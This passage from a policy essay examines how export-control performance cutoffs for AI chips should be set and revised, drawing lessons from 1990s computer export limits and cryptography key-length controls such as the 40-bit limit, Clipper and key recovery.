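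During that time, BIS could tighten the rule but not loosen it. The amendment covers everything in 3A090 and also lists the current values separately. If BIS lowered a 3A090 value, the amendment would immediately cover more chips, but if BIS raised one, the listed values would still apply. The amendment also makes much the same mistake Congress made with MTOPS by fixing the definitions of TPP and performance density as they stood on January 1, 2026, which would prevent BIS from correcting the formula for a new number format.

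An agency can respond faster, but it doesn't have to. BIS has not changed the 4,800 value since October 2022, though its 2026 policy on exports to China added a higher limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. That increase, over a little more than three years, is equivalent to doubling about every year and a half. This is very close to the hardware trend, although BIS had no formula for keeping pace with it.

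The opposite danger appeared in the 1990s. The civilian limit for tier 3 stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half, much faster than processors improved. An agency that waits too long may face so much pressure from industry that it raises the limit too far.

The Chip Security Act leaves the performance values to BIS. Huizenga's amendment says the Secretary of Commerce "shall routinely modify" the definition of a covered product, but only to keep it limited to data-centre products. This duty would exclude a gaming card that exceeded 4,800. It would not require Commerce to consider whether 4,800 was still a sensible cutoff for data-centre chips, and it sets no schedule.

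### Indexing to the best chip or to ordinary ones

An index changes the cutoff without waiting for officials to revise it. The idea is older than the MTOPS revisions. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and recommended levels that would follow advances in computing.

One simple formula would set the cutoff at 30% of the TPP of the best chip on sale, roughly where 4,800 TPP stood relative to the H100 in 2022. Based on Nvidia's chips, the cutoff would have moved as follows.

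| Best Nvidia chip | TPP | Cutoff at 30% | Chips that fall below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 4,700 | None of Nvidia's leading chips since 2020 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 10,800 | A100 |
| B300 (2025) | 60,000 | 18,000 | H100, H200 |
| Rubin (2026) | 140,000 | 42,000 | B200 |

Based on Epoch AI's shipment estimates, more than 90% of the accelerators shipped by September 2025 would fall below the 2026 cutoff. These chips are as capable as before and still supply much of the world's AI computing power. A law could keep the requirement for chips already sold, but new H100s would ship without the feature.

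An index of this kind is also easy to distort. The B300's TPP is 50% higher when calculated from 4-bit rather than 8-bit operations, so a manufacturer could raise the cutoff by speeding up a format that many developers don't use. A single unusual product would distort the index even more. Cerebras's plate-sized chip has a TPP of more than 200,000, and counting it as the best chip on sale would raise the cutoff above 60,000 and exempt the B300. An average weighted by sales would be steadier, but companies would have to report their sales.

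It would be better to index the cutoff to ordinary hardware. The main reason to raise the cutoff is to avoid covering products that households buy, and the speed of the best data-centre chip has little to do with that. A cutoff of 4,800 is 2.4 times the TPP of the RTX 5070. If Commerce kept that ratio and the TPP of mid-range gaming cards went on doubling every six years, the cutoff would reach about 9,600 in 2031, which would still cover the H100. This also fits Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's reasoning, in which the mass market determines how low the cutoff can be.

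Officials used a rough version of this method for the August 2000 limit. They expected eight-processor computers with 26,000 MTOPS to be common within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The January 2002 increase was based on a similar forecast, which turned out to be badly wrong. Commerce could avoid that mistake by basing the index on products already on sale.

### Rules that depend on the release date

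Under the date test in Mast's amendment, the ban on sales to China starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for dense chips, for chips first marketed after January 1, 2026. For most older chips, it starts at 21,000. The higher cutoff gives companies a reason to keep old designs in production. A company could also improve an old chip and argue that it was still the same product, since the amendment does not define how much a chip has to change to count as newly marketed. The older group will matter less as its chips wear out, but the cutoffs for new chips are fixed, so they will still become outdated as hardware improves.

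The National Academies subpanel proposed using dates the other way round, to release products from control. Under its "sunset" rule, a computer costing $1 million or more might come off the list after ten years and one costing $4,000 or less after two, unless an agency objected. An H100 costs about $25,000, so its limit would fall between those two, and if it were five years, the chip would come off in 2027. But age is a poor sign that an AI chip has become harmless. The H100, H200 and H800 together made up more than a quarter of the AI computing power shipped by September 2025.

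Dates work better for deciding when a duty begins, which is a separate decision from how powerful a chip must be for the duty to apply. For example, a requirement for new circuits can apply only to later designs.

### Better algorithms

Any rule that raises the cutoff faces the objection that algorithms also improve, so developers need less computing power over time to train an equally good model. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 could do 64 times as much useful training after four years, even if the cutoff never moved. If the cutoff also doubled every 1.43 years, a chip just under it could do about 450 times as much, so the index would quickly loosen a control that it seems to keep constant.

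But lowering the cutoff to make up for better algorithms soon becomes impossible. To offset four years of progress at that rate, it would have to fall from 4,800 to 75, well below the TPP of a 2023 iPhone. Whichever rule sets it, a per-chip cutoff can only briefly keep the best model someone can train from becoming more capable.

Aarne and Petrie reply that it doesn't have to. The same improvements usually make large training runs more efficient too, so a developer with more computing power stays ahead of one with less. Governments and companies with the most computing power can also use their more capable models to defend against weaker ones. In their view, an agreement needs to govern the most advanced models at any given time, even though developers with less computing power will eventually match today's best models.

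The reply is convincing when the aim is to keep a lead over a rival, as with US export controls, because only relative performance matters then. It is weaker if some abilities are dangerous at any time. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, better models elsewhere would help only if someone had already used them to prepare vaccines or detect the attempt. Aarne and Petrie accept that even small amounts of computing power might turn out to be a serious threat. In that case, they would rely on police and intelligence agencies, since governments could hardly recall the consumer chips already sold.

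They also want countries to keep renegotiating the thresholds and to tighten limits on clusters of chips without secure hardware if these prove more dangerous than expected. An automatic index would spare countries some of that bargaining, but if it could only rise, it would not address its critics' main worry, that models trained on chips below the cutoff could become dangerous. A safer version would let the cutoff rise with ordinary hardware but allow officials to stop an increase, or reverse it for new chips, when tests show that such models have become dangerous.

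## Cryptography key-length limits as a precedent

While the US government was revising its limits on computer exports in the 1990s, it also limited the strength of encryption in exported software. It measured strength by a single number, the length of the key, and later offered companies a higher limit if they promised to build in government access. Opponents of governance features on AI chips often cite this history.

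### What key length measures

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible values. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Someone without the key can try one value after another, and on average will find the right one about halfway through.

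A cipher may also have a flaw that makes guessing the key unnecessary. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, used key length as their measure of strength but warned that cryptographers would call this rash. Key length gives the theoretical maximum for a cipher's strength, as TPP does for a chip's performance.

Key length is much easier to increase than TPP. Blaze and colleagues pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key usually takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key. To double TPP, a chip designer has to pay for more silicon or a newer manufacturing process.

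### The 40-bit limit

Until 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, blocked most encryption exports under regulations that classed cryptography as a weapon, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). That July it reached a deal with an association of software publishers that let companies export mass-market programs using the RC2 or RC4 cipher with 40-bit keys. The deal also gave the industry two meetings a year to ask for looser limits.

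The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the detailed conditions. A program could not let its user lengthen the key or run the same data through both ciphers, which might have made the encryption stronger. The State Department set a separate limit of 512 bits for the longer keys that computers use to agree on an encryption key. To check a product, the department sent the company data and a key, then compared the encrypted result with the correct answer.

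The committee could find no specific analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Critics saw at once that 40-bit keys were weak. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* quoted an executive at the computer company NeXT who said that a few hundred of the company's workstations could break such a key in a day.

### Clipper and key recovery

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It used 80-bit keys, and the government kept a copy of each chip's own key, split between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a coded field that let officials with a court order recover the key for that call.

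In 1994, Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, showed that a user could get around the 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to test this field. The user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 40 minutes, and would then have Clipper's strong encryption without the government access. The owner of an AI chip would similarly want to disable the location check and keep the computing power.

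In 1995 the administration proposed letting companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if they "properly escrowed" the keys, meaning that an approved party held copies. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) made a broader offer in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996). The rule, which took effect on December 30, 1996, promoted key recovery, a feature that lets officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge. IEEE (1996), an engineers' association, reported that products with key recovery would face no limit on key length.

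A company could also export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if it submitted a plan to develop or sell products with key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration renewed the permission every six months if the company met the milestones in its plan. These products mostly used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977.

The offer rewarded companies for promising a feature they had not yet built. At the end of 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) dropped the required plans and six-monthly reviews, so companies could keep exporting 56-bit products even if they had never delivered key recovery.

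### How people broke the keys

The prediction about workstations came true in 1995, when a researcher in France used idle machines to break a 40-bit key. The National Research Council describes that attack and another by a student at MIT. Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, reported a much faster one by Ian Goldberg, a student at the University of California. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, then built a machine to show that DES was insecure too.

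| Date | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | EFF's machine, which cost under $250,000 | 56 hours |
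| January 1999 | 56 bits | EFF's machine and a worldwide network of computers | Nearly 23 hours |

EFF's machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to custom chips that did nothing but test keys. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, those chips had more than 37,000 search units. Together they tested about 90 billion keys per second. The team was lucky to find the key in 56 hours, after covering only about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken nearly five days.

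The machine cost about three times as much as the MIT computer but tested roughly 100,000 times as many keys per second. This comparison is rough because the two tested different ciphers. Ordinary progress in computers over two and a half years would explain only about a threefold gain, and most of the rest came from building chips for a single job. An index based on the general hardware trend would have missed that jump, and it could also miss a new type of AI chip.

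Blaze and colleagues had warned about custom chips in January 1996. They estimated how much time attackers with different budgets would need to find a key, and what key length would stop each of them.

| Attacker's equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Length needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle computers | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| $10,000 of programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
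| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| $300 million of custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) recommended keys of at least 75 bits for protection against the richest attackers of the day. For protection over the next 20 years, it assumed that the computing power available at a given price would double every 18 months, or about 13.3 times in that period. Each doubling cancels one bit of key length, so the paper added 14 bits and recommended 90.

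Their estimate for custom chips was too optimistic for a first machine. They estimated three hours for a $300,000 machine, but EFF spent almost $250,000 and needed nearly five days for an average search, about 40 times as long, partly because most of its budget went on research and design. An error of that size hardly matters for key length, because five or six extra bits make up for it and add very little computation for users. The same error in a cutoff for AI chips would defeat its purpose, because a cutoff 40 times as high as 4,800 would exempt even Nvidia's Rubin.

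### Wassenaar and the end of the limits

By late 1998 other governments were revising their limits too. On December 3 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to stop controlling encryption with keys of 56 bits or fewer, according to USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998). They also agreed to start controlling mass-market software with keys above 64 bits, which had previously been exempt.

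A German statement, translated as *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), emphasized that the United States did not get an international requirement for key recovery. It also said that controls would begin at 56 bits, whereas the American summary exempted 56-bit products. The difference mattered because DES keys were 56 bits long.

On January 14, 2000, the United States dropped most of its own key-length limits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government buyers, usually after a technical review. Companies could also export retail products to governments. Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained prohibited. The rules now depended mostly on who was buying a product and how the company sold it, rather than on key length. Mass-market products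 with keys longer than 64 bits did not qualify for the simplest treatment until June 2002, when the Bureau of Industry and Security removed that limit.

EFF's machine probably helped end the 56-bit limit, since the administration announced looser rules two months after its July 1998 search. But the 1996 offer was due to expire that December anyway, and software companies had been asking for looser limits for years.

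### Flaws found in 2015

The limits also led companies to make separate export versions of their products. Netscape, for example, offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to most foreigners. Websites had to work with both, so the standard for secure web connections included weak "export" options. Many sites still supported these options 15 years after the rules stopped requiring them.

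In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could request the site's export option, and the site would send a 512-bit key. A bug made several popular browsers accept this weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could break the key in several hours on rented computers for about $100, then read or change the traffic. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates still offered such keys.

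That May, researchers disclosed Logjam, a related flaw in a different method of agreeing on a key, also limited to 512 bits. Most of the vulnerable sites used the same prime number in their calculations. After spending about a week preparing for that number, an attacker could break each connection in around a minute.

AI chips could have a similar problem when a covered product and an exempt one use the same die. If the firmware for a gaming card leaves out location checks, a smuggler might try to load it onto a server card. Manufacturers could prevent this by making each chip accept only firmware signed for its own model.

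### Similarities to chip cutoffs

Officials used a single number to measure capability for both encryption and chips, then needed further rules to stop people from combining weak products. An encryption user could apply DES three times with different keys, a method called triple DES. The National Research Council wanted the government to let companies export 56-bit products easily, but only if their design prevented this. Triple DES is like pooling chips that fall below a cutoff, except that running a program three times takes very little computing.

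Hardware progress made the encryption limits obsolete and may do the same to a chip cutoff. The remedy was simpler for keys. Faster computers left users of short keys exposed, so the limit had to rise, and the National Research Council recommended raising it periodically as technology evolved. For chips, however, better algorithms are a reason to lower the cutoff. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, says export controls will have to cover more and more hardware.

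Companies also built products exactly at the encryption limit, much as Nvidia set the H20's TPP just under 2,400. The National Research Council found that many American companies also weakened the encryption in products they sold in the United States, although no law required it, because they wanted to sell the same product at home and abroad. A feature mandate gives companies less reason to weaken their products.

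CNAS also proposes exempting chips with certain security and governance features from new export restrictions, a bargain like the one of 1996. Companies would have to install the features before they got the exemption, which would avoid one weakness of the key-recovery offer.

### Differences between software and chips

Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, and a good programmer can write an encryption program from a published description. A survey quoted by the National Research Council had found 1,181 cryptography products worldwide by March 1996. The 1996 rule exempted encryption code printed in a book but controlled the same code on a disk. EFF published the complete design of its machine on paper because putting it online might have been a crime.

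Encryption software was exported as source code printed in a book, which isn't possible with a physical chip like the H100. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and they depend on equipment from a small number of suppliers. The National Research Council found in 1996 that export controls had worked reasonably well on encryption hardware and less well on software. That finding gives some support for controlling chips, although it is little help in judging China's ability to develop its own.

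The committee also found that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad, so they had some effect even on software. But it could not tell how much of the slow adoption the controls had caused, because few Americans used encryption either.

A larger difference is that the cryptography rules made users' data easier to access, while a feature mandate need not expose a chip owner's data or reduce the chip's performance. The 40-bit limit worked by leaving people's data easy to read, and Clipper and key recovery gave officials a way around strong encryption. CNAS makes this distinction by contrasting Clipper with the iPhone's secure processor, which blocks unauthorised software and helps deter theft.

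Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites the Clipper chip as proof that built-in controls create a single point of failure. CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks could use software on existing chips, whereas Clipper required new hardware with a secret algorithm. The comparison fits best for a feature that reads what a chip is computing, because it would expose the chip owner's data, as Clipper did.

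### Lessons for AI chips

Lewis argues in *H200* that this history shows chip controls themselves are a mistake. He says encryption limits let foreign companies displace American software makers until the government lifted them, and that chip controls will likewise strengthen China's industry. He draws the same lesson from the computer limits of the 1990s.

The 1996 evidence only partly supports Lewis's account of encryption. The National Research Council warned that strong foreign competitors could emerge, but found that they had not yet filled the gap left by American products. Lewis also writes that American companies became dominant after the limits ended, which suggests that the damage was not permanent. His argument is mainly about denying sales, so it applies to a feature mandate only if buyers dislike the feature enough to choose another supplier.

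The method Blaze and colleagues used to choose a key length would apply to chips better than the key length they chose. They started with an attacker's budget and worked out how much protection would defeat it. Someone setting a chip cutoff could start with the training run that a law should cover and estimate what the same work would cost on chips below the cutoff. For example, matching the arithmetic performance of 10,000 H100s with H20s would cost about $460 million more than buying the H100s. If a developer might pay that much to avoid a governance feature, the cutoff should be low enough to include the H20.

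Publishing that calculation would also make the cutoff easier to revise, because officials could repeat it with new prices and chips. By contrast, nobody could check whether the reasons for a 40-bit limit still held, because the National Research Council could not find them. The 1996 rule had one useful safeguard, an expiry date, which forced the administration to reconsider the 56-bit offer within two years. A chip law could set a similar date for reviewing its cutoff. Keeping the old cutoff in force until the review was finished would be safer than letting it expire automatically, which would let companies ship chips without the feature.

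Outside testing is also worth copying. Clipper's designers kept its algorithm secret, but Blaze experimented with the hardware and still found a way to defeat the government's access. Commerce could publish enough of a location check's design for researchers to test it properly, and invite them to attack it before requiring it on millions of chips.
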